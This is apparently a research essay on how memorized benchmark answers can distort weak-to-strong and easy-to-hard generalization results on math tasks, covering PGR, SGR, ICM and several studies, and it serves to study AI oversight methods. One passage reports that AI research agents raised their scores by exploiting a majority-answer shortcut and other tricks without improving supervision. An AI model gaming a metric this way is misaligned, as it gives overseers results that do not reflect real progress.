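CE is the cross-entropy, which penalizes a mismatch between two predictions. *f*(*x*) is the strong model's prediction (not the share *f* above), *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the weak label, and *f̂*(*x*) is the strong model's prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, after which the student's rounded prediction counted three times as much as the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

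A model that remembers the label of a training question will probably be confident about it, and the added confidence term would help the model keep that answer when the weak label is wrong. But the term would equally help it keep a confident answer that came from skill, so the higher performance gap recovered (PGR) is not by itself evidence of recall. Measuring PGR separately on fresh questions would show which kind of answer the term mainly helps the model keep.

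### A weak supervisor with memories of its own

So far the supervisor has done equally well on both groups of items. If it has memorized some of the test too, its score on those items rises and the gap for the student to close shrinks. In all four illustrative cases in the table, the strong model has memorized 30% of the items, and on unseen items the supervisor, student and ceiling score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60.

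| Illustrative case | Supervisor on memorized items | Student on memorized items | Ceiling on memorized items | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student recalls | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Weak labels suppress recall | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Supervisor recalls many answers | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Supervisor recalls as well as the ceiling | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

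In the third row, memorized items carry only 24% of the weight because the supervisor has already closed most of the gap on them. In the last row, no gap remains on those items, so the student can only fall behind the supervisor there. This pulls the measured PGR below the 0.25 the student achieves on unseen items, even though it still answers 90% of the memorized items correctly. Memorization would badly inflate every model's accuracy on this benchmark while making PGR too low.

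The most realistic row depends on the pair of models. Burns and colleagues' models all had the same pretraining data, so supervisor and student had seen the same questions but had not necessarily memorized the same ones. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the share of training text a model has memorized grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. This fits the larger gains that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in larger models. A very small supervisor paired with a very large student is therefore probably closer to the first two rows than to the last two.

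This reasoning is less reliable for models from different developers. In the same comparison, memorization rates differed widely between model families, and more capable models did not always have higher rates. For example, OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes because it was trained on more text. A Qwen supervisor may well have memorized more of MATH-500 than a larger Llama student, since Qwen2.5 was much better at completing those problems from partial prompts.

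If the supervisor has memorized the problems it labels for training, its labels will be more accurate than they would be on new problems, and the student will get better supervision than the experiment is meant to simulate. Calculating PGR entirely on fresh test problems would not correct for this. The supervisor's memory of test problems affects only its own score, because it never labels them for the student.

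### Results for individual items

An overall PGR cannot show which of these cases applies, but results for individual questions can narrow it down. Goel, Strüber and colleagues published such results for 15 of the language tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the weak supervisors, 82.5% for the strong students and 86.3% for the strong models trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

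Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. They say that only successful elicitation can explain these correct answers. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

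Elicitation in this sense includes recall. If the strong model has memorized the answer to a question and the supervisor has not, that question will usually fall into the group where only the ceiling model is right, along with questions the strong model can solve through skill. Separating the two kinds would require also splitting the questions by whether they appeared in the strong model's training data. These strong models already averaged 75.1% before weak training, so they could probably answer many of the questions from the start, and weak training does not account for all of the 71.9%.

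PGR has the same problem, because it doesn't include the strong model's score before training. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without weak training. If a model can already produce a memorized answer from the question alone, it doesn't need weak labels to elicit that answer, but PGR still counts the answer as a gain from the weak labels when the supervisor gets the question wrong.

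Goel and colleagues also found that students gained less on tasks where they and their supervisors made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Memorizing the same answers would contribute to this pattern by making the two models disagree less often, but so would having the same skills, and the study did not test for memorization.

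### Does recall count as elicitation?

One could argue that memorized answers don't bias the measured gain, because weak-to-strong training is meant to elicit a model's knowledge, whether the answers come from memory or reasoning. Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as "everything the strong model knows." If a future model's training data includes a description of a security flaw in a program, its overseers will want that information, and a method that elicits it has worked.

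The objection holds when the aim is to find out what a model has read, because a benchmark of memorized facts would be a good test of that. But researchers use math problems to stand in for judgments that a supervisor cannot make, and for two reasons, success through recall may not carry over to those judgments.

Memorized answers may be easier to draw out. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model learned codes more accurately when it already had some latent knowledge of them from pretraining, and it also learned them faster when that knowledge was strong. The paper's explanation is that training can amplify a weak association instead of building a new one. If math answers behave the same way, even poor labels might bring out memorized solutions while leaving most of the model's skill unused.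 The comparison is loose, though, because the model was trained on the facts themselves, whereas a weak-to-strong test uses questions outside the training set.

Language models also seem to store some memories and skills differently. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes changes to a model's weights that damaged its memorized text, recall of facts and arithmetic but left logical reasoning at around its original level. A method could therefore affect recall and logical reasoning quite differently, but mathematics can't be grouped with just one of them because it needs both calculation and logic.

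However, *LIMO* (2025) reports that surprisingly few well-chosen examples can elicit complex mathematical reasoning if the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining. If that is right, skill may be about as easy to elicit as memory. Such results need the same check as weak-to-strong results, because a few examples could also bring out stored answers if the test problems were in the pretraining data. *LIMO* also uses carefully chosen demonstrations, which a weak supervisor may be unable to provide.

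A model also has no memorized answers to problems that humans can't solve, so PGR on unseen problems is the better guide to whether weak supervision would work on a superhuman model. This holds even if recall and skill turn out to be equally easy to elicit on today's benchmarks.

### What pretraining has to supply

If weak-to-strong generalization does not need stored answers, it must normally rely on something else from pretraining. Several theory papers from 2026 suggest that it relies on features, which are directions in a model's internal representation that correspond to useful properties of the input. A feature for divisibility would help with any problem about divisors, whereas remembering that the answer to the 2²⁴ problem is 7 helps only with that problem.

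In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce learning to the search for one direction. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, and the inputs vary most along a direction *v*. The correct label is *y* = *f*(*v*\*·*x*), where *v*\* is the direction that matters for the task and *f* is a fixed function. The weak supervisor uses the same formula with a direction somewhat different from *v*\*. Pretraining finds *v* from unlabeled inputs, and the strong model then starts from *v* and trains on the weak supervisor's labels.

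The outcome depends on how well *v* lines up with *v*\*. A random starting direction has an overlap with *v*\* of only about 1/√*d*, which is close to zero when *d* is large. For sufficiently hard functions *f*, a model that starts there makes no progress even with correct labels. If pretraining puts the model close enough to *v*\*, training moves it closer until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it. The proof guarantees this only for starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of *v*\* for the three functions that Yao and colleagues worked out, but in simulations, starting up to about 50 degrees away was sometimes enough.

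Students in this model cannot recall answers, because pretraining never includes a label. Real pretraining data is messier, so Yao and colleagues also trained students from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless, using 1-billion-parameter models as supervisors. Students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints succeeded, and the gains then leveled off.

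Pythia cannot have memorized these labels, because both sets of chatbot replies date from 2022 and its training data is older. The increase in memorization over pretraining therefore cannot explain this result. Students did best when a simple linear classifier could already predict the right judgment from the checkpoint's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, how well the classifier did this accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. These results are good evidence that features alone can support weak-to-strong generalization in a language model, at least for judging chatbot replies.

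*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives pretraining a smaller role. Pretraining narrows the strong model's search to a subspace that contains the right direction, such as 128 of 1,024 dimensions in the simulations, and the weak labels then pick out the direction within it. Most of the relevant neurons that started with enough overlap reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. This illustrates elicitation without recall, but it does not prove that PGR on the target task is above zero, because the theorem guarantees an accuracy limited by the weak model's errors. The strong model counts as better mainly because it keeps its other abilities while learning the new task.

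Some theories explain weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student is a larger network than its teacher and starts from zero. It learns the useful part of the teacher's labels first, and stopping training early keeps it from learning the rest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also removes the student's advantages in size and early stopping. Its student sees the teacher's labels on a limited number of new inputs and, depending on that number, can retain more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise.

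Yao and colleagues accept that this is possible in such settings but argue that large language models need pretraining in practice. Either way, the theories concern what a student can do with inputs it has not seen, so they apply to PGR<sub>U</sub> and do not show how much recall adds to the measured figure. Yao and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning, where short, widely copied answers make recall much more likely than in judgments of chatbot replies.

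## Weak-to-strong and label-free studies that use math

Weak supervision can work without memorized answers, but we cannot tell from theory how much of a particular math result came from recall. That depends on each study's model, problems and contamination checks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* is a good place to start because it reports a very strong result on GSM8K and discusses contamination.

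### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues removed the weak supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), needs only a pretrained model and a set of unlabeled examples. In the math version, each example is a GSM8K problem with a solution that a language model wrote, and the label is true or false depending on whether the solution is correct. ICM looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It scores a set of labeled examples *D* as follows:

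$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is an example and *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, ICM could get a high score by labeling every solution as true. For GSM8K, the only rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. In the problem about 36 sodas, ICM would lose points for labeling both a solution that ends in 14 and one that ends in 11 as true.

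Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labeled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and picks the one with the highest score.
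4. It keeps the change if *U* has gone up. If *U* has gone down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often for large drops and less often as the search goes on.
5. It returns to step 2, and may pick an example that already has a label, which lets it correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,560 GSM8K examples, trained Llama 3.1 8B on them and tested it on 2,971 others. The trained model judged 77.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels and 75.1% after training on labels from GPT-4o. Without training, it scored 48%.

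Wen and colleagues thought this result was too good to be true. They reran ICM on a copy of the data without labels, and one team member replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks make it very unlikely that labels leaked during the experiment, but they can't rule out that the model had seen the answers in pretraining.

### The case against contamination

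Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's training data, so they gave four indirect reasons to worry less about contamination. One is that Llama judged GSM8K solutions no better than chance before training. But a few thousand true-or-false labels can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so Llama must already have had most of what it needed to reach 78% after training. The near-chance score didn't reveal what ICM later elicited, whether that was skill or memorized answers, so it can't rule out memorization.

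*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) makes a similar inference about MATH-500. Its base model solved 393 of 491 problems alone, and its framework solved another 72. The paper concludes that memorization cannot explain those 72, because the base model had failed them. However, a model can fail a problem under one prompt and solve it under another. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 361 MATH-500 problems without its chat template and 253 with it. The model therefore failed at least 108 problems with the template that it solved without it, although its weights, and any answers stored in them, were the same.

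The paper takes contamination more seriously than most. It counts up to 214 of the 393 solved problems as possibly contaminated, and it draws its main results from Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark that appears to be much less exposed. The figure of 214 matches Qwen's 54.6% completion rate applied to all 393 problems. It would be too low if Qwen was more likely to solve problems it had seen.

Wen and colleagues also rely on their choice of model. They ran most of their experiments on Llama, and they cite evidence that random rewards raise Qwen's benchmark scores but not Llama's. Wu and colleagues made that comparison on MATH-500 and did not include GSM8K in their memorization tests. The evidence about Llama and GSM8K is mixed. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 2.3 to 6.2 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, depending on the prompt, and Senatorov and colleagues concluded that a smaller Llama model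 had trained on part of GSM8K.

Their best argument comes from an experiment with data that was certainly not in the model's pretraining. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies, trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on these labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, and recall of those labels cannot explain this result. But it did worse on math and coding. On a hard math test of the reward models themselves, most scored close to chance. The exception was a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which scored 66%. The uncontaminated evidence therefore supports ICM much better for chat than for math.

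### How much a verification task protects against recall

The remaining argument is that judging solutions as true or false looks different from the original GSM8K data. This offers some protection, because the model has to judge a solution that another model wrote and gets no credit for reciting a memorized one.

A model that remembers the answer is 14 can still reject every solution that ends in another number without following the reasoning. It misjudges only solutions that reach 14 through faulty steps, which Wen and colleagues counted as incorrect. Judging may also make recall easier, because the model only has to recognize an answer that is already in the prompt, much as in Singh's *LeakScale* tests.

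Errors in the answer key would help to distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that remembers the key. The key gives 11 for the soda problem, but the correct answer is 14. A model that works the problem out would accept a solution ending in 14 and be marked wrong, while a model that remembers the key would accept 11 and be marked right. Such errors are rare in GSM8K, but a study with thousands of examples might include enough of them for a rough check.

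Even if Llama remembered some answers, they probably don't explain why ICM did almost as well as correct labels. If both kinds of training do equally well on remembered problems, the overall gap of 1.1 points comes entirely from the other problems. If the gap on those other problems were 5 points, Llama would have to remember 78% of the test (1.1 = 0.22 × 5), and none of the evidence about Llama suggests a share close to that. Recall could still distort the comparison if ICM brought out many more remembered answers than correct labels did. But Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 69% of the problems in GSM1k, so a model of this kind can judge many of these solutions without remembering them.

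In another control, Wen and colleagues used labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors in random places. These labels worked much less well. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. Random errors contradict the model on problems where it is confident, while ICM's errors probably fall on problems where it is unsure. That confidence could come from skill or from memory, so this control doesn't help distinguish the two.

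ICM may have bigger problems than contamination. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on harder versions of such tasks, including judging math solutions when the training set had many more examples of one label than the other. All the existing methods it tested did significantly worse under these conditions. Combining methods helped only sometimes.

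### Claude agents and Qwen3

Jiaxin Wen also co-led *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The study used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the researchers then applied two of the methods to math and coding, changing only the settings.

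The math task was again to judge whether solutions were correct. The training problems and one test set came from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection of problems for reinforcement learning. A second test set came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Anthropic reported that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and the other method reached 0.75. Most of the researchers' hand-tuned methods reached only about 0.2.

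Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they ensured that the datasets "cannot be simply solved by memorizing pre-training data", but they don't describe how. Even if this is true, a model could still have memorized the answers to, say, a third of a dataset.

The math task could be solved without any supervision, because each problem came with several solutions and the most frequent answer was often correct. One agent noticed this, ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model always choose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. The agents also found several other ways to raise their scores without improving the supervision.

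The shortcut works because correct solutions agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. It could work even better if the models that wrote the solutions had seen the problems in training, because the majority answer would then be right more often. Memorization by models that are neither the supervisor nor the student would raise the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the math and coding data also worked on the second test sets, so testing on the AIME would not reveal this effect.

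Recall in Qwen3-4B-Base itself is easier to assess because Wu and colleagues tested the same model. The table shows how many of each year's 30 problems the model completed word for word or answered correctly.

| Share of problem shown | AIME 2024 completed | AIME 2024 answered | AIME 2025 completed | AIME 2025 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
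| 100% | – | 2 | – | 2 |

The model had clearly seen some of the 2024 exam. The results show no such sign for 2025, since the three completions at 80% could be predictable endings. This result is useful because Qwen3 came out a few months after the February 2025 exam, so the dates alone don't rule out exposure. The model also seems to remember more questions than answers. If it had memorized the answers to about five of the 60 AIME problems, recall could directly affect about 8% of that test, which is too little to produce a PGR of 0.94.

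The DAPO problems are a bigger concern because many come from old public competitions and Wu and colleagues did not test them. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* found no overlap between DAPO and the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs, so the AIME test does not repeat the training problems. But Qwen3-4B-Base could complete over a fifth of MATH-500 from partial prompts, and it may well have memorized a similar share of the DAPO test. In the weighted average for PGR, memorized problems can count for more than their share of the test.

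The method with a PGR of 0.75 most needs a check for recall, because it relies heavily on predictions the strong model makes before any training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say these predictions were much weaker on code, where the method made results worse. Either skill at math or familiarity with the math problems could explain the difference.

The agents developed both methods on chat data, so they could not have tuned either one to remembered math answers. The results are therefore decent evidence that the methods draw out more of Qwen3-4B-Base's math knowledge, but they don't show that all of this knowledge is skill rather than memorized answers. The results may also not carry over to other models. One of the agents' best methods gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with production chat data, though Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial.

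### Weak-to-strong training on written solutions

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had models write out solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The strong model was Llama 2 70B, and the supervisors were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B.

Training on all of the supervisor's solutions gave a PGR of only 0.08 to 0.22 on GSM8K, and −0.26 on MATH with Gemma as the supervisor. Yang and colleagues then showed the strong model four of the supervisor's solutions, had it solve the training problems too, and kept only the problems on which both models gave the same answer. Training on this smaller set raised PGR on GSM8K to between 0.71 and 0.79. On MATH, too few problems passed this filter with Gemma or Mistral as the supervisor, so they added randomly chosen problems on which the two models disagreed. PGR on MATH rose to between 0.29 and 0.72, depending on the supervisor. A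 further stage trained the model to prefer solutions that ended in its own most frequent answer.

Agreement between the models is a sensible sign of a correct answer, but it also favors problems that both models remember. Yang and colleagues do not mention contamination among the limitations of their study. Even so, there are three reasons to think that recall played a small part:

- Llama 2 70B scored only 0.8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, one of the smaller drops that Zhang and colleagues found.
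- When Llama 2 7B and the strong model agreed on a MATH training problem, they were right only 46% of the time. If both had memorized many of the answers, they should have been right much more often.
- The strong ceiling on MATH-500 was only about 18%, which leaves little room for remembered answers.

The low ceiling also makes PGR depend on only a few problems. With Gemma as the supervisor, the whole gap on MATH was about 31 of the 500 test problems, so a PGR of 0.65 represents only about 20 more correct answers.

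Mistral 7B is the supervisor most likely to have memorized part of GSM8K, since ConStat estimated that exposure raised its score by about 8 points. It scored 59.5% as the supervisor, compared with 33.8% for Llama 2 7B. Memorized answers could have narrowed the gap and improved Mistral's labels. Yang and colleagues' results can't separate these effects from those of its greater skill.

They also tried a newer benchmark, OlympicArena, which was released after their strong model, Llama 3 70B. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved 37 of the 313 test problems, and the strong model solved 49 after both stages of training. The result is encouraging, but chance could explain a difference of 12 problems. A new benchmark can also contain old problems, and olympiad problems are usually public long before anyone collects them into a benchmark.

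A later study, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), compared DeepSeek models that wrote out their reasoning with ones that gave only the answer. With written reasoning, the strong ceiling on GSM8K was 80.4%, the supervisor scored 74.8%, and the student scored 75.2%. With direct answers, the ceiling fell to 30.9%, and the student did slightly worse than its supervisor. If the strong model had stored most of the final answers, training it to give them directly should have worked better. The result doesn't rule out memorized solutions, which the model might have to write out before it reaches the answer.

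Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question. When the classifier predicts that it can, the method uses the strong model's own label instead of the supervisor's. With Qwen-14B as the strong model and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this raised PGR on the science benchmark SciQ from 0.45 to 0.71. Lang and colleagues also report that the classifier carries over to math. The classifier is trained on whether the strong model's answers are correct, so it treats remembered answers the same as ones the model worked out. On a contaminated benchmark, the method would protect remembered answers from the supervisor's mistakes, and PGR would rise even if the supervision elicited no additional skill.

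### Judges that remember the answer

A model that judges solutions can also have memorized the test. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trained reward models to choose the best of several solutions to MATH-500 problems. Versions with 7 billion parameters chose a correct solution for 49.8% to 52.6% of the problems, and a version based on Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct did so for 56.2%. The paper compares the larger model's result to weak-to-strong generalization because the training labels came from a weaker scoring method.

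The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete over half of the MATH-500 problems from partial prompts, and larger models usually memorize more. The 72B judge may therefore have recognized more of the right answers, and it improved on the best 7B version by only 18 problems. The larger judge also did better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, averaging 67.5 compared with 65.5. Remembering the final answer helps less there, so the larger judge is probably also more skilled.

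Debate is another proposed form of oversight, in which strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) measures debate's success by the judge's accuracy. If the judge had memorized answers from a contaminated math benchmark, debate would look less useful than it is. Suppose the judge remembers the answers to 30% of the problems, and debate raises its accuracy on the rest from 60% to 70%. Its overall accuracy goes from 72% to 79%, so the measured benefit is 7 points instead of 10.

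Memorization by the debaters could have the opposite effect. The debater with the correct answer could repeat a published solution, which is likely to be clearer and easier to check than an argument it had to work out. The judge would then do better than on a problem that nobody had solved.

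## Easy-to-hard generalization on MATH and similar benchmarks

Easy-to-hard experiments train a model on correct answers to easy problems, so a weak supervisor's errors and memorized answers don't affect the result. But the trained model could still score higher if it has memorized answers to the hard test problems. Two studies from 2024 established the framework for this research, using models that are weak by 2026 standards. Later studies have disputed how broadly their results apply.

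### The supervision gap

Hase and colleagues compared three scores on the same hard problems: from a model without training, from the same model trained on easy problems, and from the same model trained on hard ones. They summarized the comparison as the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy-trained score} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{hard-trained score} - \text{untrained score}}$$

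An SGR of 0% means that easy training did not help on hard problems, and 100% means that it helped as much as hard training. "Training" here includes putting solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The main experiments gave Llama 2 70B eight or ten such examples. The table shows the results with 95% margins of error.

| Benchmark | Easy examples | Hard test problems | Number of hard problems | SGR (%) |
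|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 1,588 | 96 ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and math) | high school | college | 603 | 97 ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 427 | 72 ± 93 |
| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 333 | 79 ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues concluded that training on easy data recovers 70 to 100% of the supervision gap, but only the ARC figure is precise. The GSM8K result is consistent with anything from 19% to well over 100%. Training on easy data also became less effective as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college-level questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, compared with 57% for third-grade examples.

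### How easy examples could unlock memorized answers

Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems when prompted only to think step by step, and 56.2% when the prompt included eight solved examples of mixed difficulty. The examples mostly show the model how to lay out a solution and where to put the final answer, since eight are too few to teach it arithmetic.

Training on easy examples could also lead a model to recall memorized answers to hard problems. Easy and hard examples share a format, so either kind could have this effect, and the scores would look just like easy-to-hard generalization. Kocyigit and Yildirim showed that training on clean data can restore a model's recall of leaked answers in this way. In their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, the part of the advantage specific to the leaked test grew with model size. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check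 whether the test questions were in the models' training data, so they could not be certain that the models were generalizing "rather than reporting memorized hard question answers".

Suppose a model solves 30% of the hard problems without training, 48% after easy training and 50% after hard training. SGR is (48 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 90%. Suppose also that the model has memorized 20% of these problems, and its accuracy on them rises from 20% to 95% after either kind of training. Those problems add 0.2 × 75 = 15 points to both gains. The unseen problems add 3 points to the gain from easy training and 5 to the gain from hard training, so SGR on them is 60%.

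Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction pushes it toward 100%. Even if easy training had not helped on unseen problems, the model would have scored 45% and SGR would have been 15/20, or 75%, which is within the range Hase and colleagues reported.

This bias arises only if training changes how much the model recalls. If the model answered 95% of the memorized problems correctly in all three conditions, those problems would cancel out of both differences, and SGR would be the same as on unseen problems. This is an advantage over performance gap recovered, which does not use the untrained score. If recall is equal after easy and hard training, it also cancels when the two trained models are compared directly. In the example, they differ by 2 points overall and by 2.5 on unseen problems. The finding that easy data is nearly as good as hard data would therefore still hold,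 but most of the benefit from both would come from recall.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples helped only by teaching the format. They replaced the examples with trivial questions in the same format, such as what people use to wash dishes, and found that performance depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as their format. This is good evidence that the examples did more than teach a format, but it doesn't rule out recall, because real benchmark questions might be better than trivial ones at prompting a model to recall related test answers. The control covered MMLU and StrategyQA but not GSM8K, where examples made the biggest difference.

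The best evidence about GSM8K is that Llama 2 70B did almost as well on GSM1k, also with worked examples in the prompt, so the examples must have elicited mostly skill rather than memorized answers. But the GSM1k comparison did not cover GSM8K's official training set. Most of Hase and colleagues' test problems probably came from that set, because they drew on 8,792 GSM8K problems and the official test set has only 1,319. They did notice signs that Qwen-72B had been trained on another benchmark, StrategyQA, with written reasoning.

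### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues suspected that the ability to judge solutions carries over to hard problems better than the ability to write them. So they trained a generator to write solutions and an evaluator to score them, both on easy problems (levels 1 to 3 of MATH). The evaluator learned to predict whether each step was correct, whether the final answer was correct, or both.

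The evaluator had two uses. In reranking, the generator wrote up to 1,024 solutions to a problem. The method added up the evaluator's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, the generator trained on problems from all difficulty levels, and the evaluator scored its solutions. Only the easy problems came with correct answers.

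Reranking with a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%. Both figures include easy problems. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's percent accuracy by difficulty level. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions.

| Source of easy solutions | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
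| PRM800K | fine-tuning only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K | plus reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath | fine-tuning only | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath | plus reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The gains on hard problems are small. MATH-500 has about 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, so reinforcement learning added about seven correct answers in one case and three in the other. The reranking results are better evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, because the evaluator beat majority voting by a wider margin on harder problems.

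Memorized answers could affect either model. A generator that had memorized an answer would produce it in many of its 1,024 attempts, and an evaluator built from the same base model might recognize it. The generator's memorization would also help majority voting, so only the evaluator's memorization could make reranking look better by comparison.

Sun, Yu and colleagues chose not to report a gap measure such as SGR because some models trained only on easy problems beat models trained on all the problems. In one comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning on only easy problems and their answers scored 14.1% on hard problems, while one also trained on hard problems and their answers scored 10.7%. Memorized test answers don't readily explain that result, since both models started from the same weights.

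### What Llemma had seen

Both the generator and the evaluator started from Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers published its math training data. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of that data for 30-grams shared with MATH test items. About 7% of the test questions had a match, but only 0.6% of the reference solutions did.

They also read 100 of the matches between a question and a web page. The page gave the correct answer in 50 cases, usually with a different solution from the one in MATH. It had no solution in 41 cases, and the answer was missing or wrong in the other 9. A search for copies of the reference solutions would have missed nearly all the pages that gave the correct answer.

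The next table shows how well the 34-billion-parameter version did on problems with and without a match. The shares are rough estimates, based on a ratio of about 1:2:2:3:3 between the levels.

| MATH level | Problems with a match | Share of level | Accuracy with a match (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2% | 72.7 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 3% | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 56 | 6% | 30.4 | 26.9 |
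| 4 | 94 | 7% | 14.9 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 181 | 13% | 6.1 | 6.4 |

EleutherAI, which announced Llemma, called it surprising that the model did no better on problems in its training set. The level 5 result is the most informative. Llemma solved 6% of the 181 level 5 problems with matching pages in the training set. It would have solved about 30% if half of those pages gave the correct answer and it had recalled half of those answers. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a small effect from memorization is still possible.

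This is the best reason to think that recall did not produce the results of Sun, Yu and colleagues. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered only the data used to turn Code Llama into Llemma, not Code Llama's own earlier training data. Azerbayev and colleagues also tested Llemma before any fine-tuning on easy problems, and that fine-tuning might bring out memorized answers that the model did not give at first. But Llemma's standard MATH test included four worked examples in the prompt, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to have hidden many of these answers.

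Exposure differed by difficulty, with matches about six times as common at level 5 as at level 1. People may discuss hard competition problems more, or hard problems may be longer and have more chances to match. Either way, an easy-to-hard experiment tests the model on the part of MATH where exposure may be greatest. Recall also has the most room to raise scores there, although long solutions are harder to recite.

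### Disputes over how far the gains extend

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that earlier studies had overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. They measured difficulty by how language models perform instead of how hard people find a problem. Using results from thousands of models, they estimated an ability θ for each model *j* and a difficulty β for each problem *i*, so that

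$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty, β, has a 50% chance of solving it. Human measures of difficulty often disagreed with β. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with β on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

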